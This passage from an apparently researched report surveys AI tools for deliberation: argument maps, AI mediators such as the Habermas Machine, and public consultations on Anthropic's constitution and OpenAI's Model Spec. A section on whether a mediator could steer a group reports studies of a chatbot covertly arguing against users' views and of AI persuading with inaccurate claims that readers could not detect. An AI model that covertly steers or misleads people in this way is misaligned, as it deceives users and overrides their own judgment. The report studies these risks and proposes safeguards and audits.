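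The same researchers tested whether maps help people who only read them. They randomly assigned American adults to verbal or visual puzzles, with the model's explanations presented either as maps or as text with headings and bullet points. Both formats had the same content. Participants answered each of 15 questions, read an explanation, and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations supported a wrong answer. The results cover the 204 people who passed the attention checks.

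| Effect of maps, compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong explanation and chose the right answer | 13 percentage points more often | 23 percentage points less often |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 points lower | 0.74 points higher |
| Mental effort | 0.53 points higher | 0.94 points higher |

On the verbal puzzles, the benefit came from the hard questions, where people with maps followed a wrong explanation 20 percentage points less often. That is about 0.8 fewer mistakes over the four hard questions where the model was wrong. When Wang and colleagues also counted the correct explanations, the advantage on hard questions shrank to about 6 points, which could be due to chance. A third of all the explanations were wrong, so being suspicious helped more than it would with a more accurate model.

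Policy arguments are mostly verbal, so this is some evidence that maps can help officials catch a model's mistakes. But the readers who benefited were less satisfied than people who read text, found the system harder to use and felt they had learned less. They had not drawn the maps themselves, so some of the resistance to maps comes from the work of reading them, which a model cannot do for the reader. The benefit seems to have gone mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, though the researchers treat part of that analysis as exploratory.

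### Correcting a map

In GroundWork, the model can suggest changes to the user's working map, but none take effect until the user accepts them. Vink and colleagues demonstrate the system with a researcher who asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing therapy. The software found sixteen points in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen came from studies of mice. In the clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the combination and 36.0% of those who received the existing therapy alone. The assumption that the results in mice would carry over to people appeared in none of the papers, so the map marked it as inferred.

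In a second demonstration, closer to policy, an analyst uses five public reports to judge whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. GroundWork compares the evidence with both possible answers in a table, and most of it fits both, which is useful to know before briefing a minister. However, the table follows Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which did not improve analysts' accuracy in Mandel and colleagues' experiment, so software that fills it in may save time without improving the judgment.

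The demonstrations show what the system can do when its developers use it. Vink and colleagues also walked four professionals through it in video calls of about an hour. All four recognised the kind of reasoning it displayed, but some said it left out how much each source should count. A lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, and an immunologist discounted papers that had not passed peer review. A data analyst was reluctant to hand over the work of organising documents, calling it "my way of learning to understand those documents". The study shows how well the maps suit professional habits, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the maps lead to better decisions.

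*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) lets users argue with a chatbot through a map of its arguments. When the chatbot answers, other language models vote on whether the map is valid, readable and complete, and the chatbot repairs a map that fails. In some types of map, users can change the confidence value of each argument. In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept another request to review a paper, and the map rates the case for accepting at 40%. The researcher has more free time than the model assumed, and raises the confidence of the argument about free time from 0.60 to 0.90. The rating rises to 52%, and then to 63% after the model drops an objection that no longer applies.

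This makes it easy to find the assumption that matters, but a councillor who wants 20 mph signs could keep raising numbers until the map supports them. Glassbox instructs the model to adopt the user's edits or give reasons for rejecting them. No one has tested whether this would stop a determined politician.

Nowak and colleagues also checked whether drawing maps improves a model's answers. They gave two models 2,245 questions from three benchmarks, with the voting switched off. When the software chose the type of map, accuracy ranged from 1.9 percentage points below ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 0.7 above it. Any benefit would therefore have to come from how people use the maps, which Nowak and colleagues have not yet tested. They also caution that a map shows the reasons in a model's written answer, which may differ from the process that produced it. This matters a great deal to someone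 deciding whether to trust the model, but less to a council that can check those reasons against traffic data.

### Comments on an ordinary draft

IARPA's REASON programme does not use maps. Its manager, Steven Rieber, had introduced analysts to structured techniques, but they told him they were too busy to use them, according to DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. REASON's software is therefore meant to work like a grammar checker. An analyst writes a report as usual, then presses a button to get comments, which the analyst can ignore. The program might point out another report that contradicts the draft's main claim, or a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

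In the speed-limit dispute, such a program might show someone drafting a briefing paper that the paper omits the national study of 20 mph schemes. The writer would benefit directly without learning a notation, and nobody else would have to read a diagram. Of these designs, this one best fits the evidence on why earlier tools failed to spread.

It is not known whether the REASON software works. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) announced nearly four years of development with "no guarantee of success", and proposals were due in May 2023. IARPA's *REASON* page says an independent team will test whether the software leads to better reports, but it gives no results, and none appear to be public as of December 2026. Commercial chatbots can now comment on a draft in much the same way, so analysts may not need to wait for the programme's software, but they still need its test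 to learn whether such comments improve their reports.

Other research has not filled the gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators, found no paper that tested whether decisions made with the tools were faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

### What cheap maps would change

Language models remove most of the labour of drawing a map, but someone still has to check it. In the British water review, experts spent about eleven times as long checking the Consult tool's sorting as the tool took to do it. Checking a map could take longer, since a reviewer must judge the links between statements as well as the statements. Checking would still cost much less than having a trained facilitator at every meeting.

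Models could also spare contributors most of the effort. Residents could write or talk as they like, then confirm that the map represents them fairly. It would no longer matter much that the benefit goes to readers, because contributors wouldn't have to draw the maps.

However, people also learn by drawing maps. The Princeton students improved after about 100 hours of analysing arguments themselves, and nothing suggests they would have gained as much from reading finished maps. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that policymakers who rely on models may lose their analytical skills. They recommend that institutions stay able to do the work without a model, and that a named person answer for each decision. They offer no data on how fast such skills fade, but the advice fits what GroundWork's data analyst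 said about learning from documents.

If argument maps took little work to make, a journalist or an opposition party could map a minister's speeches without permission and publish the contradictions. That might make it harder for officials to be vague, although easier mapping would not in itself give them a reason to be clear. Ministers might respond by giving better reasons for their decisions, or they might give fewer reasons.

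Adoption over the next few years should help show why governments seldom used argument maps. If the main obstacle was the labour of making them, use should rise now that a language model can draft a map from the minutes of a meeting. If it doesn't, the more likely reasons are that officials find maps tiresome to read or would rather not make their reasoning public.

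## Experiments with AI as mediator of group deliberation

Besides drawing argument maps, a language model can take over other parts of a facilitator's work, such as keeping order in a meeting, helping people prepare for one, or drafting a statement that the whole group might accept. Researchers have tried such AI mediators with several thousand people, often with random assignment.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

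Google DeepMind named its mediator after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other. As Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it, each question takes a group of about five people a quarter of an hour:

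1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging from that person's opinion.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting an election, and shows the group the statements that do best.
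5. The participants rank these statements themselves, which decides the winner.
6. Everyone privately criticises the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

The count uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose five residents have written about the speed limit, and the second model predicts these rankings:

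| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents 1 and 2 | 20 mph signs everywhere | A trial near schools | Keep 30 mph |
| Resident 3 | A trial near schools | 20 mph signs everywhere | Keep 30 mph |
| Residents 4 and 5 | Keep 30 mph | A trial near schools | 20 mph signs everywhere |

Only one resident ranks the trial first, but it wins because it beats each of the other statements three to two. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model can write dozens of them.

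However, it does not protect a minority. If Resident 3 came to prefer signs everywhere over the trial, signs would win three to two, even though Residents 4 and 5 like them least. Polis would give such a statement a lower score because one opinion group rejects it. In the Habermas Machine, only the drafting and the round of criticism can protect the minority.

### The 2024 study

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to write statements for the others. These mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

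This is a modest lead over amateurs, since none of the human mediators did the job professionally. They also had no round of criticism in which to improve their drafts. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view.

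Criticism improved the statements. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised version over the original about two times in three. To test whether they valued it more only because they had worked on it, the researchers gave other groups some revisions that used their criticisms and some that ignored them. The groups preferred the ones that used them. Revision also gave the minority view more weight. On average, 29% of a group held that view, and its weight rose from 29% in the first statement to 36% in the revised one.

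The machine also increased agreement within groups. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of the group on each side of a question, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. When one member of a group of five changes sides to join the majority, the score rises by 40, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five discussions. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

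AI may not be the only reason opinions converged. In an exploratory analysis, they converged in a similar way when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may come from having a mediator who hears everyone privately and proposes a common text, and AI may make that process quicker and cheaper.

Finally, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly, with three one-hour sessions on nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. This assembly did not hear from experts before deliberating, as ordinary citizens' assemblies do, so any new evidence that changed people's minds came from other participants.

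Some critics object to the goal of maximising consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the aim of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement that everyone recognises. That answers part of the objection, but the machine still selects statements that people are likely to endorse, and a group may endorse a vague statement more readily than a useful one.

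### Participation, equality and quality

Several of the same researchers later assessed what the machine could do for democracy in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They organise their assessment around the difficulty of achieving mass participation, an equal say for everyone and careful deliberation together, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. For example, a referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but requires little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates carefully but has room for only a few people.

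Their case on participation rests on the amount of text a model can read at once, which grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But the experiments had only tested groups of up to five, and a statement meant to please thousands could be bland and hard to check against the opinions people had actually expressed. They therefore suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage.

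Layers make the process easier to check but can distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, six of the ten people at a table could decide its position, six of ten tables could decide a cluster's, and six of ten clusters could decide the final result. The outcome could then rest on 216 people out of 1,000 (6 × 6 × 6). Random seating makes such an extreme case very unlikely, but seating people by neighbourhood could produce something much closer to it.

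Participants have an equal say only if the second model predicts everyone's rankings equally well. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Better training data would partly fix the problem. The original version of the second model, called a reward model, learned from about 2,100 British participants, too few of them over 65. It still predicted rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model of its day, because it had trained on people's actual rankings. Today's models are far more capable, but a council would still need to test an ordinary chatbot before assuming it would do as well.

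The case for AI mediation is weakest on quality, because the machine combines opinions without checking facts. If all five residents believe that signs slow traffic a lot, the group's statement will repeat that claim, whether or not it is true. Tessler and colleagues propose adding an AI adviser that answers factual questions, or a coach that helps people express their views. Their assessment reports no new experiment, and they leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the outcome mattered. For example, a resident who wants a 20 mph limit could demand 10 mph to try to lower the compromise.

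### Stanford's automated moderator

Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has automated a different part of the facilitator's job, moderating the discussion rather than writing a statement for the group. Its platform runs video discussions among about ten people. It keeps a queue of speakers, gives each one 45 seconds, prompts anyone who has been silent and steps in when the language becomes uncivil. It also leads the group through the arguments for and against each proposal and has members vote on whether they are ready to move on.

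In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report on a 2021 national exercise on climate and energy. In 104 small groups, 962 Americans read balanced briefing materials, discussed proposals and questioned experts. A control group of 661 people only answered the questionnaires. On 22 of the 27 questions that divided the parties most sharply, the deliberators' views changed significantly more than the control group's. The parties moved closer together, mainly because Republicans became more willing to act on climate change. On many questions, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

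The researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, shortly before the midterm elections. Among the deliberators, those who considered climate important to their vote were much more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference. Fishkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deliberation helped people connect their policy views with their vote, though they measured stated preferences, not votes cast.

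The control group had no briefing, no experts and no discussion, so the study cannot show how much the automated moderator contributed. A Finnish experiment with the same kind of platform comes closer to showing this. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that the organisers randomly assigned participants to an automated or human moderator online, or to a human moderator in the same room. Opinions on drug and fuel policy shifted in the same direction in all three settings, and almost everyone thought the event was a success.

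This is good evidence that software can keep an orderly discussion going at much lower cost. Lovio, who works for Sitra, one of the organisers, does not say how large the shifts were, so the three settings may have differed more than "the same direction" implies. The exercise was supposed to help the Finnish parliament review four citizens' initiatives, but the article does not report what parliament did with the results.

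### Reflecting with a chatbot first

AI can also prepare people for a discussion they then hold among themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone. The rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text in 391 groups of three.

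The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (effect size 0.31) or reflected alone (0.27). Solitary reflection did not detectably improve the discussion. The whole benefit seems to have come from groups whose members disagreed, where the chatbot's effect size relative to the video was 0.38. Groups that already agreed scored about the same whatever they had done beforehand.

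These effects are small to moderate, but they took only seven minutes to produce, and disagreement is where a council would want help. This is also a better test of the AI than most because it compared the chatbot with written reflection, which asked for the same kind of thinking. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot felt more empathy for opponents than those who had reflected alone or watched the video. Afterwards, they still felt more than the reflection group, but not significantly more than the video group.

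### When random choices did as well as AI

A German experiment separated the effect of AI from that of website design even more clearly. In *Supporting Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) added two features to adhocracy+, an open-source platform for public participation. One showed people a comment opposing their view and invited a reply. The other highlighted the three comments that a program scored highest for deliberative quality. In 2024, 1,356 people spent ten days discussing euthanasia or restrictions on alcohol sales, with one of the features or neither. In some groups, the software picked the comments at random, and participants weren't told.

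| Result | AI picked the comment to answer | Random comment | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per person | 12.7 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Whether people responded to each other (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Inviting people to answer a particular comment made them write more and feel that others were responding. In the main tests, whether AI had chosen the comment made no significant difference. One reason may be that the AI was not very good at choosing. It identified which side a comment was on 74% of the time on a standard test, and in an evenly divided discussion even a random comment will oppose the reader half the time. Highlighting the best comments had no significant effect on participants' ratings, however the comments were picked.

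Behrendt and colleagues note that less strict statistical tests favoured the AI in some comparisons, and a current model would classify comments more accurately. But without the random groups, the researchers would have credited the AI with an improvement that came mostly from inviting people to reply. Evaluations of the Habermas Machine and the Stanford moderator would benefit from a similar check.

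### Sending an AI instead

Even a good mediator needs participants. Habermolt, a public website, lets an AI agent take part on a person's behalf. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. It can then join debates by itself, write an opinion, draft a group statement and rank everyone else's drafts. The user can change or withdraw anything the agent has submitted.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site after 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. It measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes alone and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive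 opinions.

The agents most likely filled gaps in their notes with the model's own views. The interviewed users may also have been unusual, since there were only 33 such opinions. If the first explanation is right, a council that consulted 10,000 agents might get one model's opinion 10,000 times and mistake it for consensus. Short interviews on each topic seem to reduce the problem, but they take up some of the time the agents are supposed to save.

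Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on. The Habermas Machine may face the same trade-off, because it selects statements only by how much people like them.

### What the trials measured

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Closest measure of decision quality |
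|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Endorsement, agreement, outsiders' ratings of the statements | Rated quality of reasoning |
| Stanford's moderator | Opinions, knowledge of climate change, voting preferences | Accuracy, for the knowledge questions |
| Finnish Citizens' Parliament | Opinions, participants' experience | None |
| AI-guided reflection | Discourse Quality Index, attitudes to opponents | Quality of discussion |
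| adhocracy+ | Number of comments, participants' ratings | Quality of discussion |
| Habermolt | Similarity of opinions, language models' ratings of statements | Rated quality, but of usefulness more than reasoning |

None of the trials measured uptake or outcomes, or tested whether groups reached better decisions. Agreement is a poor substitute, because a group can converge on a mistake. Researchers could easily test decision quality by giving groups a question with a known answer that most members initially get wrong. The Habermas Machine would improve accuracy if it helped a member who is right persuade the others, but it would increase agreement without improving accuracy if it found a statement that suited the mistaken majority.

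### Language models as judges of discussion

Scoring discussions by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues had a language model apply the Discourse Quality Index. The model first classified each message as relevant to the policy or not, then scored the relevant ones on seven qualities: engagement with others, the level and content of justification, respect for groups, for others' demands and for counterarguments, and consensus-building. A participant's message scores high if they concede the benefits of facial recognition, then argue that searches with a warrant would achieve them without watching everyone, and low if they just write "I'm against it". The model scored every message three times, and each group's result was the average over its messages.

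Averaging scores by message can favor people who put more into each message. For example, if a reason is worth two points and a respectful reply another two, someone who puts both in one message averages four, while someone who sends them separately averages two. If the chatbot got people used to writing fuller messages, part of its effect could come from this.

The judge was also the same model as the chatbot that had coached the participants. If the coaching taught people to write in a style that this model scores highly, their marks would rise whether or not they reasoned better. Li and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of a second model and with human checks of 108 messages, and report high reliability. But the second model also came from Google, and if the 108 messages were spread evenly, there were only about 36 for each condition. That is enough to show that the scores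 are broadly sensible, but not enough to rule out a small bias towards the coached groups. Human coders who did not know which groups had used the chatbot could settle whether this bias exists by scoring a few hundred messages from each condition.

The older program that picked the best comments on adhocracy+ recognised politeness more reliably than justification or relevance. Behrendt and colleagues report its performance on 20 criteria, using a score that falls when the program misses real cases or flags false ones, with 1 as perfect. It scored 0.97 for polite forms of address, 0.69 for justification, 0.48 for sarcasm and 0.37 for relevance. Current models interpret text much better, but people who use them to judge comments should still report accuracy for each criterion, because a high average can hide poor performance on the most important one.

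Human judges are not a perfect standard either, as the expert raters in the SWARM research showed.

### Could a mediator steer the group?

Whoever drafts the text that everyone else reacts to has influence over the result. An AI mediator might favour one side because of its training, or because its owner configured it to. The owner could have a stake in the answer, as an AI company does when it asks the public how AI should behave.

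Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups in the virtual assembly moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured. They found no significant link, although the estimate was in that direction and the test could have missed a modest effect. The mediator was also meant to be fair, so the result doesn't show how far a biased one could move people. The best evidence on that comes from conversations between one person and one AI.

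AI is very persuasive in such conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change participants' views on British policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. AI also raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

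The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which speakers were making things up.

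Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much weaker effects in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, which for some of them covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 (about 21 points).

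Lack of opportunity explains only part of this. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject in those conversations. But even for people its arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A brief mention in a conversation about something else may be much weaker than a sustained argument. People also noticed something, because they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

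A group mediator has far more opportunity to influence people, because everyone has come to discuss the subject, everyone reads what the mediator writes, and the mediator asks them to endorse it. The Velez result is therefore less reassuring for public consultations than for ordinary chatbots. But a statement by the Habermas Machine is only about 126 words long, doesn't try to answer each reader's objections, and is criticized by people on both sides, so it should persuade less than a long private conversation. A chatbot that coaches people before a discussion is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The one in Li and colleagues' trial was instructed to be neutral, and people who used it changed their views no more overall than the other participants did, but a partisan version might have a very different effect.

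In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading may not help a consultation, because a group that votes at the end of the session votes while the effect is strongest.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the simplest protection. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) gives an example "system card" for the Habermas Machine, a public description of what the system does and where it needs human oversight. The card includes a warning that the machine does not inform participants about the issue. Such a card helps an organiser choose a suitable tool, but it cannot reveal a bias that the developer has missed or concealed.

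Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the model expects them to rank the statements, so that they can correct it. This would reveal when the model misreads people who express themselves unusually, but it would not catch slanted drafting, because if every candidate statement favours 20 mph signs, even accurate rankings will select one that does. They also propose that a human facilitator could edit the drafts, and that researchers should try to manipulate the system before anyone relies on it. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them, which helps only if they read it.

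Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if audiences cannot recognise false claims, accuracy depends on whoever builds and runs the system. Their results also suggest that limiting how much a mediator may write would be a simple precaution. Shorter messages removed the AI's advantage over expert humans, though expert humans are persuasive too.

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that give a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. Auditors could adapt this for an AI mediator by submitting opinions from invented residents, three in favour of 20 mph signs and two against, and then reversing the numbers. They would check whether the mediator's second statement favours the opponents as much as its first favoured the supporters. Bias would be much harder to find in the results of real consultations, because detecting a shift of two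 percentage points in a close vote would require nearly 10,000 people with the mediator and as many without it.

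## Public input into the values of AI systems

AI developers write documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. One sentence in such a document can determine whether a chatbot will discuss a conspiracy theory or write a political speech for millions of users. Since 2023, both companies have asked the public what the rules should be, consulting about a thousand people each time.

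### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became training material. A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not satisfy, such as for the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

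The researchers ranked these by Polis's score, which favours statements that every opinion group supports. The software had found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 85% support in each group would have scored almost exactly this (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225), as would one with 95% in one group and 76% in the other.

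Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two possible replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then uses those choices to train the chatbot.

The process excluded statements that divided the two groups. One participant wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement was included, so the model received no guidance on which to prioritize. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve any conflicts between the principles they included.

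The participants were less typical than their demographics suggest. To qualify, they had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced confused, off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT or used it, but many people who have heard of a product never discuss it with friends or family.

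### How the model differed

The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias, in nine categories such as disability | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
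| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

In its own account of the project, Anthropic calls the difference in bias "clear but small". Human raters who chatted with both models noticed little difference. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic's constitution had a slight advantage in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and that this advantage was barely statistically significant.

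The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, a constitution written by Americans made the model sound less like Americans. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality, and the model seems to have followed them by declining more often to give a political opinion. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

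This comparison isolates the effect of the constitution, but not the effect of asking the public. The two documents differed in several ways. For example, over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour. An employee who thought to add a principle about disability might have reduced bias just as much. To test whether public involvement itself matters, researchers would need to train models on several constitutions from different samples of the public and several from different groups of staff.

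None of the tests directly measured whether a model obeyed its constitution. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models and later thought this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the public model's "equivalent, or even superior, performance" as pointing towards a more democratic kind of alignment. The experiment supports the more modest claim that a developer can train on the public's principles without making a model noticeably worse.

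Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude, its commercial chatbot, but added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. By Vrydagh's test, this is probably a new contribution rather than just support for an existing plan, because the company's constitution previously had no specific focus on accessibility.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

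For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular replies rather than propose principles. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. This makes vague agreement harder, because two people who both want an "objective" chatbot may find, once they see four replies about a politician, that they mean different things by the word.

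OpenAI then gave its model GPT-5 Thinking the Model Spec and had it rank the same replies. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of replies, a random ranking would score 50%, and 80% would mean the model and a typical participant put about five of the six pairs in the same order.

The 80% agreement is high, but it may not be agreement with the Model Spec. GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have ranked the replies much the same way without the document. Repeating the exercise with no specification, or with another company's, would show how much of the agreement came from OpenAI's rules.

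The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

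OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, these included one that clarified which political discourse the rules allow. The reviewers deferred a proposal to permit erotica for consenting adults, pending more research and product development. They refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support for it, because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale.

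OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. A participant ranking four replies can see how a tailored political message would help one user, but not how a million such messages would affect an election. But the pattern also resembles what Font and colleagues found in Spain, where authorities tended to carry out proposals that cost little and did little to challenge existing policy. OpenAI says that a change is less likely to succeed the higher the rule stands in its hierarchy of instructions. It published the participants' responses, so outsiders can check how much support a proposal had, but not how the reviewers weighed it. OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants.

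### Taiwan's consultations on AI

In 2023 Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on Alignment Assemblies, online forums in which ordinary people discussed the uses, ethics and regulation of AI. vTaiwan's volunteers held their own consultation on AI the same year, for an OpenAI programme. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI told Tang that OpenAI was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy, and asked where such systems fail.

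In another transcript from the ministry, Tang discussed a survey of 1,000 Americans that the Collective Intelligence Project had run with OpenAI, and said that nobody wanted "the opaqueness of just OpenAI randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone". The report on the survey was still unfinished, so this was an early impression, and Tang already favoured public control.

In March 2024 the ministry held a deliberation about using AI to protect the integrity of information online. In a transcript on SayIt (2024), an archive of public speech, an official described the participants as statistically representative of all Taiwan. That July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers, close to what participants had supported. People across Taiwan were already complaining about scam advertisements, so the government might have acted without the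 deliberation.

Taiwan's government could respond to this deliberation because it can regulate the platforms that operate there. It has no comparable power over a model specification, which a company in California writes for users everywhere.

### What the companies said in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the causes of changes to the Spec, along with internal problems, new products and safety policy. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have followed such feedback, some of it from "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", and that it is investing in more work like the 2025 survey. Anyone at the company may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can therefore supply ideas but has no vote, and OpenAI is free to drop its plan to keep asking for them.

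Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore, who helped to run Finland's consultation on off-road traffic, reports that a small internal team wrote it. The team consulted Claude and a few outside experts, but not Claude's tens of millions of users. Landemore contrasts this with a week in 2025 when Anthropic had an AI interview nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries. The interviews show that a company can question many people quickly, but they mainly covered how people use AI and what they hope to do with it, so they offer little help in deciding what a chatbot should refuse.

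So neither company had turned its experiment into a standing procedure that gave the public a share in the decision.

### Judging an answer about values

Accuracy is little use as a measure of public input into AI values, because nobody can look up whether a chatbot should write erotica the way a council can check whether collisions fell after it changed a speed limit. Researchers can still test whether people's judgments are informed, stable, representative and consistent.

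People can make an informed choice about a principle if they know what it would lead a model to do. Huang and colleagues concede that Anthropic's participants voted on principles without seeing examples of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's participants saw examples, but judged each one separately, without weighing one principle against another. A better test would be to train a model on the principles people chose, show them its replies, and ask whether they still want those principles.

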